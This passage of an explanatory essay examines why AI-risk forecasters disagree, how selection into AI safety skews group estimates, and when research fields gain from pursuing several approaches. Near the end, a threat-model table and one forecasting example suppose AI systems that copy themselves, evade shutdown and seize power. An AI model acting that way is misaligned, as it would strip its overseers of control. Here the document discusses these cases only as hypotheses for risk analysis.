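When superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and estimated the same steps, their median for the whole argument was about 1%. Unlike a single p(doom), step-by-step estimates show where two people disagree. But Carlsmith and his reviewers ended up roughly as far apart as the experts and superforecasters in the tournament.

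Open Philanthropy also paid for disagreement through its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely humanity would be to lose control of it. Most of the winning essays gave reasons for less worry or later dates. One argued that investors did not expect AGI soon, and another was called *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A funder that wanted only confirmation probably would not have chosen them. But rewarding an essay is easier than acting on it, and the judges said they did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays.

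The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of AGI existed, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should require more transparency from AI companies. Their forecasts of when strong AGI would arrive stayed far apart, and the exchange showed that much of their disagreement was about timing, as it had been in the adversarial collaboration.

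Karger had suggested looking for this kind of agreement after the tournament. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks. People whose estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold could agree on where extra resources should go, but they wouldn't necessarily agree on every policy. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% might both fund more research but disagree about whether to halt AI development.

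### Real dissenters and appointed ones

An organisation without sceptics could ask a member to play devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that someone who really disagreed prompted people to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of a devil's advocate did. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held.

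Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reached a similar result in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a decision. Some groups agreed at the outset, others contained a minority who really disagreed, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

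These experiments suggest that it is better to hire or invite real sceptics than to ask a worried colleague to imitate one. But they measured how people thought and searched for information, not whether opponents came to agree. Participants in the institute's two projects faced real dissenters for weeks and kept their estimates, although the debate may have improved their reasons for them.

### Why so few people changed their minds

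Poor engagement plausibly explains why disagreement persisted in the tournament, but it is a weak explanation for the collaboration, where people did the reading and understood their opponents. Fifty to 100 hours did not produce agreement there, and Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have.

People can also fail to converge without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% and a worried person at 20% see the same evidence and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. Both should multiply their odds by ten, which moves the sceptic to 1.2% and the worried person to 71%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, though it stays the same in log-odds. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence that favours catastrophe by about 200 to 1. Nothing the participants expected to learn by 2030 was nearly that strong.

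This leaves open where such different starting points came from. Part of the answer may be confirmation bias, which Karger and colleagues suspect influenced the tournament's long-range forecasts. It could affect either side, and the lack of convergence can't show which.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests a broader belief that the world is fragile, rather than a special attachment to AI doom. Some people may bring that belief to AI safety and others may learn it there, since effective altruists worry about all three dangers. Some readers proposed differences in personality instead, such as openness to strange ideas, but the institute had not tested this.

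Most of the stalemate seems to come from different assumptions about how quickly the world can change, on questions that little evidence before 2030 could settle. Those assumptions might themselves be biased. One kind of bias can be checked, because in 2023 the collaboration's participants wrote down how much each answer would change their risk estimates. If testers report that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown, a sceptic who promised to move from 0.1% to 1% but stays at 0.1% will need to explain why. The same applies to a worried participant who promised to lower their estimate if 2030 passed without such a finding, but doesn't lower it.

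## How far should a reader discount an estimate from a selected group?

Eight weeks of argument did not show whose starting assumptions were right, so a reader might ask instead how people came to hold them. Worried people are more likely to join AI safety communities, and a sceptic can say that this is the only reason members give high estimates. Philosophers disagree about how much such an explanation should count against a belief.

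### "You just believe that because…"

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that his Oxford contemporaries mostly accepted the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones. Those from Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

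Finding the cause of a belief doesn't always discredit it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also supports it. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) explains that White thinks a cause like Cohen's choice of university is troubling only because it points to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that equally able people at Harvard reached the opposite view.

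The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was less troubled still. On his view, Cohen either has good reasons for his belief or doesn't, and if he does, he is lucky that his education led him to them. People in AI safety could likewise tell their critics to judge the arguments regardless of who makes them.

Vavova replies with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden cues in the video that made them find the data compelling. You have learned that there is about a 50% chance that you misread the evidence. You can't dismiss this by saying that the data were compelling and that you must have been in the other half, because people who saw the cues would say the same.

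Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that the reason can't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. If Cohen thinks Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, he should become less confident, since one group must be wrong and it could easily be his. If he has reason to think that a charismatic teacher swayed Harvard's students but not Oxford's, he can keep his view. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people must prove their own reliability before keeping a belief, because hardly any belief would survive it.

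The rule doesn't determine how far or in which direction a reader should adjust an estimate, because nobody can correct for an influence without knowing what it did. *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors* describes philosophers as still divided over whether a belief's suspect origin ever gives a reason to abandon it.

Dworkin's advice works best when there is an argument to inspect. A reader can go through Carlsmith's report step by step and disagree with his 40% or his 65% without knowing anything about his career. A reader can't check a bare "25%" this way, so how far to trust it depends on how people arrive at such numbers. Even a reader who checks every argument can be misled when a community chooses which arguments to write up. Ten sound papers on how AI might escape control are weaker evidence of danger if nobody had a reason to write up the arguments that it might not.

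### A field full of believers

Philosophy of religion is a useful comparison because its specialists are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in a god. In *Religious disagreement*, De Cruz reports a late-2014 survey of 518 academic philosophers, in which 60.5% of those who specialised in religion were theists, compared with 15% of the rest. Only 17.6% of all respondents had changed their religious outlook significantly since graduate school, so De Cruz thinks the difference probably comes from who chooses the subject.

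A later study, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018), supports this. De Cruz analysed answers from 139 philosophers of religion, 44% of whom gave their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising in the field. Seventeen had moved from belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 had moved the other way. These changes slightly reduced the number of believers in the group, so the field's theism must come mostly from recruitment.

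Most atheists who learned these figures would deny that they have to take theism more seriously because most specialists accept it, and would point to how the group was selected. To be consistent, they should be equally wary of citing the median p(doom) of AI safety specialists as expert opinion. But they can't treat the selection as evidence for atheism either. In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, Draper and Nichols (2013) argue that emotion and group loyalty distort the field, but concede that this doesn't show whether any particular position is true or any particular argument is sound.

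AI safety closely resembles philosophy of religion in why people join. De Cruz observes that someone who believes in God has a strong reason to study arguments about God, while an atheist may find them no more important than the philosophy of music. People who worry about AI have a similar reason to join AI safety.

The comparison fits less well on where the beliefs come from. Hardly anyone is raised to fear superintelligence. Most people in AI safety probably met the arguments as teenagers or adults, so their concern is more likely than a religious believer's faith to be a response to arguments. The consequences of changing one's mind also differ. Draper and Nichols point out that philosophers at religious institutions who lose their faith may also lose their jobs and put their marriages at risk. An AI safety researcher who stops worrying may lose some friends and want a new employer, but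 can probably find one. Neither group can check its central belief against events, but people in AI safety can at least score their forecasts of AI progress.

De Cruz applies Vavova's rule to her own field. She concludes that a Christian has no reason to think he is unreliable merely from learning that most of his colleagues also came to the subject through their faith. She is more troubled by the narrow range of views the field considers, mostly Christian theism and scientific naturalism. She compares this to choosing carefully among three answers to a puzzle, then discovering that someone has torn out pages listing 27 more. A forecaster who has compared only a few possible futures with AI should be less confident for the same reason, though including the missing futures could raise or lower the risk estimate.

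### Working backwards from a selected median

If we knew exactly how a group formed, we could estimate what the wider population thinks. Suppose again that people's estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, and that everyone at or above some threshold joins. Let μ be the population's median, σ its standard deviation, t the threshold and m the members' median, with all but σ converted from percentages to log-odds. Half of the people above t are also above m, so

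1 − Φ((m − μ)/σ) = ½ [1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A reader who knows m and is willing to guess t and σ can try values of μ until the two sides match.

Suppose the members' median is 23%, the threshold for joining is 10% and the population's standard deviation is 1.5 in log-odds. The population's median is then also 10%. At that median, half the population joins, so the median joiner is at the population's 75th percentile, 0.674 standard deviations above its median. In log-odds that is −2.20 + 0.674 × 1.5 = −1.19, or 23%. With the same threshold and standard deviation, the 25% median from the 2026 Summit would imply a population median of about 12%.

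Nobody knows the threshold or the spread. The table shows, for different guesses, what median in the wider population would produce a median of 23% among members.

| Joining threshold | Standard deviation 0.75 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 18% | 12% |
| 10% | 22% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 16% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The answers run from 0.3% to 23%, and none of these guesses is unreasonable. More extreme assumptions give implausible results. With a threshold of 20% and a standard deviation of 1.5, the population's median would have to be 0.016%, and fewer than one person in two million would be worried enough to join. The result also depends on how the chance of joining changes with a person's estimate. If it rises smoothly, at the rate that fitted the Summit's answers, a members' median of 23% implies a population median of 4.6% instead of 10%.

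Looking more closely at the members' answers is of limited help. The middle half of them would run from 16% to 34% in the top left case and from 18% to 34% in the bottom right case, although the populations' medians differ more than seventyfold. The lowest answers are more informative, since about 23% of members would answer below 15% in the first case and none would in the second. But they help only with estimating the threshold, and even if we knew that it was 10%, the population's median could be anywhere from 3.6% to 22%, depending on the spread.

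Measuring the spread would require a survey of people outside the group, which would also give their median and make the correction unnecessary. Such surveys exist for AI researchers, and they are a better guide to what those researchers think than any calculation from the Summit. The calculation is mainly useful as a warning against precise discounts. Anyone who halves an estimate because it came from a selected group is guessing at a threshold and a spread, probably without noticing.

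The correction also estimates only what comparable people believe, so if the evidence best supports 30%, a reader who moves from 23% to 10% ends up with a worse estimate.

### When the members know more

The calculation assumes that when two people's estimates differ, neither person has better reasons. Suppose instead that everyone starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Some then study evidence that is 2.75 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds rise to 2.75 to 9, or 23%, and they join AI safety. Everyone else stays at 10% and doesn't join.

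The medians are the same as before, 23% for members and 10% for the wider population. But now the members are right to be more worried, and a reader who lowers their figure to 10% discards the evidence they found. If differences between people's estimates come half from knowledge and half from error, a reader who hears one typical member's 23% should move it about halfway to 10% in log-odds, which gives 16%.

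Dormandy (2018) argues in *Resolving Religious Disagreements* that there is no agreed policy for weighing evidence affected by bias, and that some biases are reliable while others are not. Outside religion, a parent whose child has a nut allergy suspects more foods than other people do, and may well be right more often.

Knowledge doesn't guarantee impartiality, though. Draper and Nichols describe an experiment by Taber and Lodge (2006), who gave people arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The participants who knew most about politics chose to read arguments for their own side 70–75% of the time. They and the participants with the strongest prior views also shifted furthest towards the extremes. AI safety researchers who have read hundreds of papers about AI risk may therefore have learned a great deal and also become better at dismissing objections.

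People who study the same evidence but don't join could help to show whether the members' estimate reflects learning or selection. If most people who examine the arguments closely move from 10% to 23%, whatever job they take afterwards, the members' figure probably reflects what they learned. If as many people lower their estimates as raise them, and only those who raised them join, the figure mostly reflects selection. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are an imperfect test because the organisers recruited them for their scepticism.

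### Groups selected for low concern

The same calculation works in the other direction. If a population has a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 1.5, and an industry attracts only people whose estimates are below 10%, the industry's median will be 3.9%. A reader who knew how the industry recruited should correct that 3.9% up to 10%, just as they would correct the safety group's 23% down. The two groups' medians would differ sixfold even though both groups came from the same population.

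Correcting only one camp's estimate is a mistake. If a reader lowers the safety group's figure to 10%, leaves the industry's at 3.9% and averages the two in log-odds, the result is about 6%, well below what the population believes.

The upward correction is just as uncertain. If the industry loses only people whose estimates exceed 20%, a median of 3.9% among those who remain implies a population median of about 5%. The correction should be smaller for AI researchers, few of whom have left to work on safety, than for employees of a company that worried people refuse to join. Low estimates can also come from knowledge. Engineers who work with a system every day may be calm because they have seen how often it fails at simple tasks.

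### How to read a group's estimate

A reader who meets a new figure, such as "experts put the risk at 20%", can go through four checks:

1. **Who was asked?** Find out how many people answered, how many declined and what their jobs are. The topic of a survey can change who replies. In De Cruz's survey about religious disagreement, 25.5% of philosophers were theists, compared with 14.6% in an earlier general survey of the profession. She suggests that the topic attracted people with an interest in religion, and that her sample also included more people from less prestigious departments.
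2. **How did they come to be in the group?** Look for anything that links membership to the answer, such as a career that makes sense only for people who are worried, or one that worried people avoid. Where there is such a link, look for a survey of similar people outside the group before attempting a correction. If the members have evidence that outsiders lack, try to read that evidence.
3. **Did they answer independently?** Check whether they wrote down their answers before a discussion, and whether they relied on the same few sources.
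4. **What did the organisers pool, and how?** Read the exact outcome and deadline, which differ between surveys. Then find out whether the figure is a mean, a median or an average of log-odds, and look at the full range of answers if it is available.

Suppose the 20% is the mean of 40 answers from people at a conference on AI risk who had just heard a talk on the subject, and their median answer was 8%. The 20% then mostly reflects a few very high answers, and the 8% comes from people who chose to attend and had heard the same talk. A reader could reasonably start from 8%, put a wide range around it and look for a survey of people who were not there. The reader would need some further reason to go as low as 2%.

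## When does a field gain from pursuing several approaches?

A research field can divide its members among several ideas, and it may need only one of those ideas to succeed. A reader who distrusts a 20% risk estimate, by contrast, still has to settle on some figure or range.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) distinguishes believing in an idea from pursuing it. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all use X-ray images because they agree that X-rays give each of them a better chance than guesswork with toy models. But only the models could have revealed this particular structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

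People who share a worldview can therefore spread their work across several approaches, while available jobs can lead people with very different views to work on the same one.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). A group of any size is twice as likely to succeed with A as with B, and everyone knows this.

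| People on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 9 and 1 | 60% | 15% | 66% |
| 7 and 3 | 60% | 26% | 70% |
| 6 and 4 | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 5 and 5 | 58% | 29% | 70% |

The split helps because adding people to A soon makes little difference. The tenth person raises A's chance of success by only 0.06 percentage points. Moving that person to B raises B's chance from zero to 15%. A would also succeed in most of the cases where B does, but the field's overall chance still rises by about six percentage points.

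The last column assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Kitcher simplifies his algebra by assuming that they can't both succeed, which gives the split of seven and three an 86% chance. At the other extreme, B might work only in cases where A works too, perhaps because both depend on the same doubtful assumption. The three people on B would then add nothing, and the field's chance would be about 60%. Ten research agendas can therefore offer much less protection than they seem to if they would all fail for the same reason.

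Splitting the group also stops helping if each extra person adds as much to an approach's chance of success as the one before. Suppose n people give A a 0.06n chance of success and B a 0.01n chance. Putting all ten people on A again gives 60%. Putting seven on A and three on B gives 42% and 3%, or 44% for at least one success. Even if B were as good as A, the same split would give only 52%, because both approaches would sometimes succeed and the second success would be redundant.

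Redundancy matters less when successful approaches can be combined. A molecule has one structure, so finding it twice is pointless, but a company can use two safety methods on the same AI system, and one may catch a fault that the other misses. Kitcher's model leaves out this extra benefit of variety.

He does consider approaches that achieve little until enough people work on them. For example, approach A might have a 60% chance of success and approach B a 30% chance if each has at least four people. With one person, an approach has 16% of its full chance, with two 50% and with three 84%. Putting six people on A and four on B then gives a 72% chance of at least one success. But if each approach needs all ten people to reach its full chance, and the chance rises with group size in a similar way, splitting them seven and three gives only about 50%, compared with 60% if all ten work on A. A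 small field can therefore do worse by starting many projects with too few people than by choosing a favourite.

### Who takes the less promising job?

If everyone wants the best chance of personally using the right method, all ten will choose A. Kitcher suggests that ambition can solve this problem. Suppose there is a prize for success, and each person who used the winning approach has an equal chance of getting it. In the first example, ten people on A each have a 6% chance of the prize, while the first person to switch to B has a 15% chance. People keep switching until seven are on A and three are on B, where nobody gains by moving. Selfish ambition therefore brings the field close to the best split, instead of leaving its chance of success at 60% with everyone on A.

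A need for critical mass can block this. When B needs four people to reach its full potential, someone who switches alone has a chance of only 4.7%, so everyone stays on A. Two people who switch together have 7.5% each, up from 6% on A. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can take their students with them may make a field more flexible. By the same reasoning, a funder who wants to test an unpopular idea may do better to hire a small team than to give one person a grant.

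All this requires people to judge each approach's chance of success and to know roughly how many others are working on it. Kitcher defends the exact probabilities as an idealisation of the ordinary sense that an approach has too many or too few people. But a community that misjudges those probabilities will distribute its people badly across approaches, even if its incentives are excellent.

### When less communication helps

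Researchers learn how good an approach is by trying it, so once everyone drops an approach, nobody learns any more about it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and found that a group sometimes does better when its members share less information.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works for 50% of patients, but not whether the new one works for 50.1% or 49.9%. The true figure is 50.1%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they favour, then updates their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

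A doctor using the new drug averages 501 successes per round, but will see fewer than 500 about 46% of the time by chance. If all the doctors see the same unlucky results, they may all go back to the old drug. They already know how well that one works, so nothing they see afterwards can change their minds. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some of them don't see the unlucky results. They keep using the new drug and may eventually collect enough data to persuade the others.

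Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of less communication mostly disappeared. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and it had none when the drug worked for 52.5% or more. Larger groups also gained little. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, rings reached the right answer 100% of the time and fully connected groups 99.12%, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected groups took 20.

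Isolation helps mainly when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equally good. AI safety may meet some of these conditions, since the field is fairly small and its experiments often give ambiguous results. But nobody has measured where the field falls in the model, and Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real communities match which settings.

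They also point out that cutting communication is an odd remedy for a shortage of good data. A field can get the same protection if some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or if everyone demands more data before dropping an idea. These remedies have limits too. In another version of the model, groups whose members were both very stubborn and poorly connected often had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

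More communication can also help. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members push their own view regardless of the evidence, and well-connected groups do better. If a few people are biased, separating the rest from one another could therefore make matters worse.

### The ulcer story

Philosophers often illustrate Zollman's result with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients. On the usual account, his study convinced doctors that bacteria could not cause ulcers, and they concentrated on stomach acid for decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium was the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Palmer had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly.

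In *Rethinking the History of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this story by analysing the text of research on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. They found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, so Palmer's results can't have been the main reason. They suspect that other historical examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

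The story still shows that a field can drop a correct idea too early. But if doctors had stopped working on bacteria before Palmer, slowing the spread of his results would have done little good. Paying a few laboratories to continue might have helped.

Kitcher's example of continental drift is more encouraging. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if believing the theory was unreasonable at the time. But few people remember the minorities who spent their careers on theories that turned out to be wrong, so counting only successes like this one makes stubbornness look more valuable than it is.

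### Searching for ideas nobody has thought of

The doctors in Zollman's model know their options, but researchers often have to find new ones. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon proposed a model of this search, which Weisberg describes in *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each point on a landscape stands for a research approach, and its height shows how much researchers can learn from that approach. Researchers can't see the landscape in advance, so they learn its shape by moving around.

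Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated three kinds of researchers: some ignored what others had done, "followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided those approaches. Groups of followers did worse than groups of researchers who ignored one another, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, because it gave them more discoveries to build on.

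Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson challenged this praise of mavericks in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), arguing that some of the original work's conclusions resulted from errors. They showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that learning from others can be of little help on more complicated landscapes. In such models, the benefit of variety depends heavily on the shape of the landscape and on what the researchers can see.

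On a rugged landscape, which has many separate peaks, a researcher who only moves uphill can get stuck on a low one. *Better than Best* compares two ways of copying in groups that face this problem. When everyone copies the best solution found so far, the group soon gathers in one place and may never find a higher peak. When people copy any solution better than their own, they stay spread out for longer and tend to end up with a better answer. For a young research field, this is a reason to be wary of a single admired template for good work, even if that template is the best so far.

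In these simulations, a researcher who finds a better approach knows that it is better, and so does anyone who copies it. In AI safety, people may disagree about whether a new method has made systems safer or only made them look safer. A group that can't tell which approaches are better gains much less from pursuing several, because it may not recognise the best one when somebody finds it.

### What happens when a star dies

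The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

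After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. Within about five years, the increase had offset the decline. Non-collaborators' output of papers in the top 1% for citations rose by 38%, while their output of rarely cited papers did not rise.

Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought in ideas from outside it. Much of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star. The newcomers' work seldom overturned the subfield's accepted views.

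The stars seem unlikely to have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. As evidence, they found that newcomers' papers rose by 18% where the star had been especially well funded and by only about 1% elsewhere. They also found weaker evidence that fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators held influential positions.

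So a field can lack outside approaches even if nobody rejects them. An AI safety organisation that reviews every proposal fairly could still miss good ideas because people with different assumptions never apply. But Azoulay and colleagues studied only the life sciences, and they warn against applying their results to fields that work differently.

Their results also don't show that science as a whole gained. The newcomers published no more in total than they would have otherwise, so their extra papers in these subfields replaced work elsewhere. A dominant figure may also help a new field by giving it shared methods and assumptions. Azoulay and colleagues therefore call the overall effect on society ambiguous.

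### Knowledge and bias in the same person

Muldoon (2013), in *Diversity and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, reviews several of these models and attributes many of the benefits of dividing research to differences between researchers. He also discusses the burdens of diversity, including on evaluation. When people in a field use very different methods, someone has to judge work they don't fully understand.

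*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2017) examined roughly 100,000 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health. Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant's work if they had previously cited it. Close reviewers were better at telling strong proposals from weak ones, as measured by the research that followed, but they also favoured work in their own area more than its quality justified. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so excluding them could have led to worse decisions.

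By analogy, replacing every insider on an AI safety funding panel with a neutral outsider could be a mistake. Keeping the insiders and adding experts close to other approaches would probably be better, since all of them would bring knowledge and their biases would point in different directions. We can't tell from Li's data how well such a mixed panel would work.

Bias can affect results as well as funding decisions. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes (*Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, 2024). The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. Much of the difference came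 from how the teams set up their analyses.

Having opponents in the field made this bias visible, but it didn't make either side's work good. Other participants rated the teams' methods without knowing whose they were, and gave lower marks to those of teams with strong views in either direction. A field may therefore gain more from people with moderate, differing views than from equal numbers of partisans on each side.

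Partisans can do good work together under the right rules. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019). They estimated each editor's politics from how much that person contributed to conservative and liberal articles. Articles with a balanced mix of committed editors from both sides were of higher quality than articles whose editors leaned the same way. The difference was clearest for political subjects but also appeared in science. The mixed groups argued for longer and used Wikipedia's policies more.

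The editors were not randomly assigned to articles, so articles that attracted both sides may have differed from the others in other ways. Wikipedia also requires editors to cite sources and has procedures for settling disputes. The mixed teams might have done much worse without these rules, so a research field that recruits its critics without agreeing on standards of evidence shouldn't expect the same benefit.

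In ordinary workplaces, the average benefit of team diversity is tiny. In *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024), Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined results from 615 reports. Differences in demographics, professional background and ways of thinking all correlated positively with performance, but every average correlation was below 0.1, so each kind of difference accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex or creative tasks, which include most research.

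This is consistent with Kitcher's example. Most of the reports studied people who worked together in a team, where disagreement can slow everyone down. In Kitcher's example, the people working on A never need to cooperate with those working on B. A field made up of several like-minded teams, each pursuing a different approach, could get much of the benefit of variety without disagreement slowing each team down.

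### Paying to keep options open

A funder deciding whether to support a second approach should compare what one more researcher would add to each, rather than ask which approach is better. The comparison depends on how many researchers already work on the favoured approach, how many the alternative needs, and how likely the alternative is to work if the favoured one fails.

Whether a field gains from pursuing several approaches also depends on how sure it is which one is right. Kitcher considers two rival theories, one of which is true. Let the outcome be worth 1 if the whole field works on the true theory and −1 if it works on the false one. If the field divides and the evidence settles the dispute, the outcome is worth 0.8, because some people worked on the false theory. If the dispute remains open, it is worth 0. Suppose a divided field has an even chance of settling the dispute, so that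 dividing is worth 0.4 on average. If the evidence gives one theory a 60% chance of being true, putting everyone on that theory is worth only 0.2 on average, so dividing is better. If the chance is 90%, putting everyone on it is worth 0.8, which is better than dividing. With these numbers, the two policies are equally good at 70%.

A field has less reason to pursue several approaches when time is short. Researchers who expect superhuman AI within two years have little use for an approach that needs ten, however promising it is. A shared belief about timing is therefore especially harmful if it is wrong. Researchers will have abandoned slow approaches that they had time to finish if AGI comes later than they expected, or started projects that they can't complete if it comes sooner.

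A funder could still give most of its money to the favoured approach while reserving a smaller share for approaches that few people believe in. It could also give long grants to laboratories that would find it expensive to switch approaches. Researchers who accept a lower chance of success for the field's sake may need better pay or job security. When reviewers disagree about which unusual proposals are promising, the funder could hold a lottery among those that meet a minimum standard, so that the panel's shared tastes don't decide every case.

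Some approaches should still lose their funding eventually. Tobacco companies paid for research on other causes of lung disease, which helped them cast doubt on the harm from smoking long after the evidence was strong. Continuing to fund a weak theory can delay action as well as waste money. A funder can reduce this risk by agreeing with researchers at the start on what result would end the project, and by paying for enough people and time to obtain it.

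## Does a shared outlook narrow the dangers that get studied?

A research field can pursue ten approaches to one danger and neglect all other dangers. Researchers judge which dangers are worth studying based on their threat models, and each of the main threat models for AI seems urgent only to people who accept certain assumptions.

| Threat model | How the harm comes about | Why it might look urgent |
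|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Systems with goals nobody intended evade control and seize power | AI will soon surpass people, and nobody will be able to verify its goals |
| Seizure of power by people using AI | A company head, president or general uses AI in place of soldiers and officials who might have refused orders | AI will soon do the work of everyone a coup needs |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Firms and governments hand work and decisions to AI until people's wishes hardly count | Institutions serve people mostly because they need their labour and consent |
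| Misuse | Criminals, terrorists or states use AI to build weapons or attack computer systems | Lack of skill is what stops many would-be attackers |
| Present harms | AI makes unfair decisions about jobs or loans, exposes private data or spreads falsehoods | The harm is already happening, often to people who can do little about it |

A person can worry about all five dangers, but the first two, unlike the last, depend on AI becoming far more capable soon. Someone who holds the superintelligence worldview may therefore treat present harms as small by comparison without having studied them.

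### What 272 experts feared

A broad panel of experts can give some idea of what a narrower group might be missing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. The organisers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves on a public form. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications.

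The panel overlaps with the AI safety community but is much broader. Many of the paper's co-authors took part as experts, including a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as well as lawyers, consultants and bank staff. Of the participants who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies.

The organisers used an existing list of 24 kinds of risk, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. They spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the organisers thought comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

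The five dangers with the highest average severity scores were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (unsafe haste in an AI race), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The table also includes misalignment, which was not in the top five.

| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
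|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

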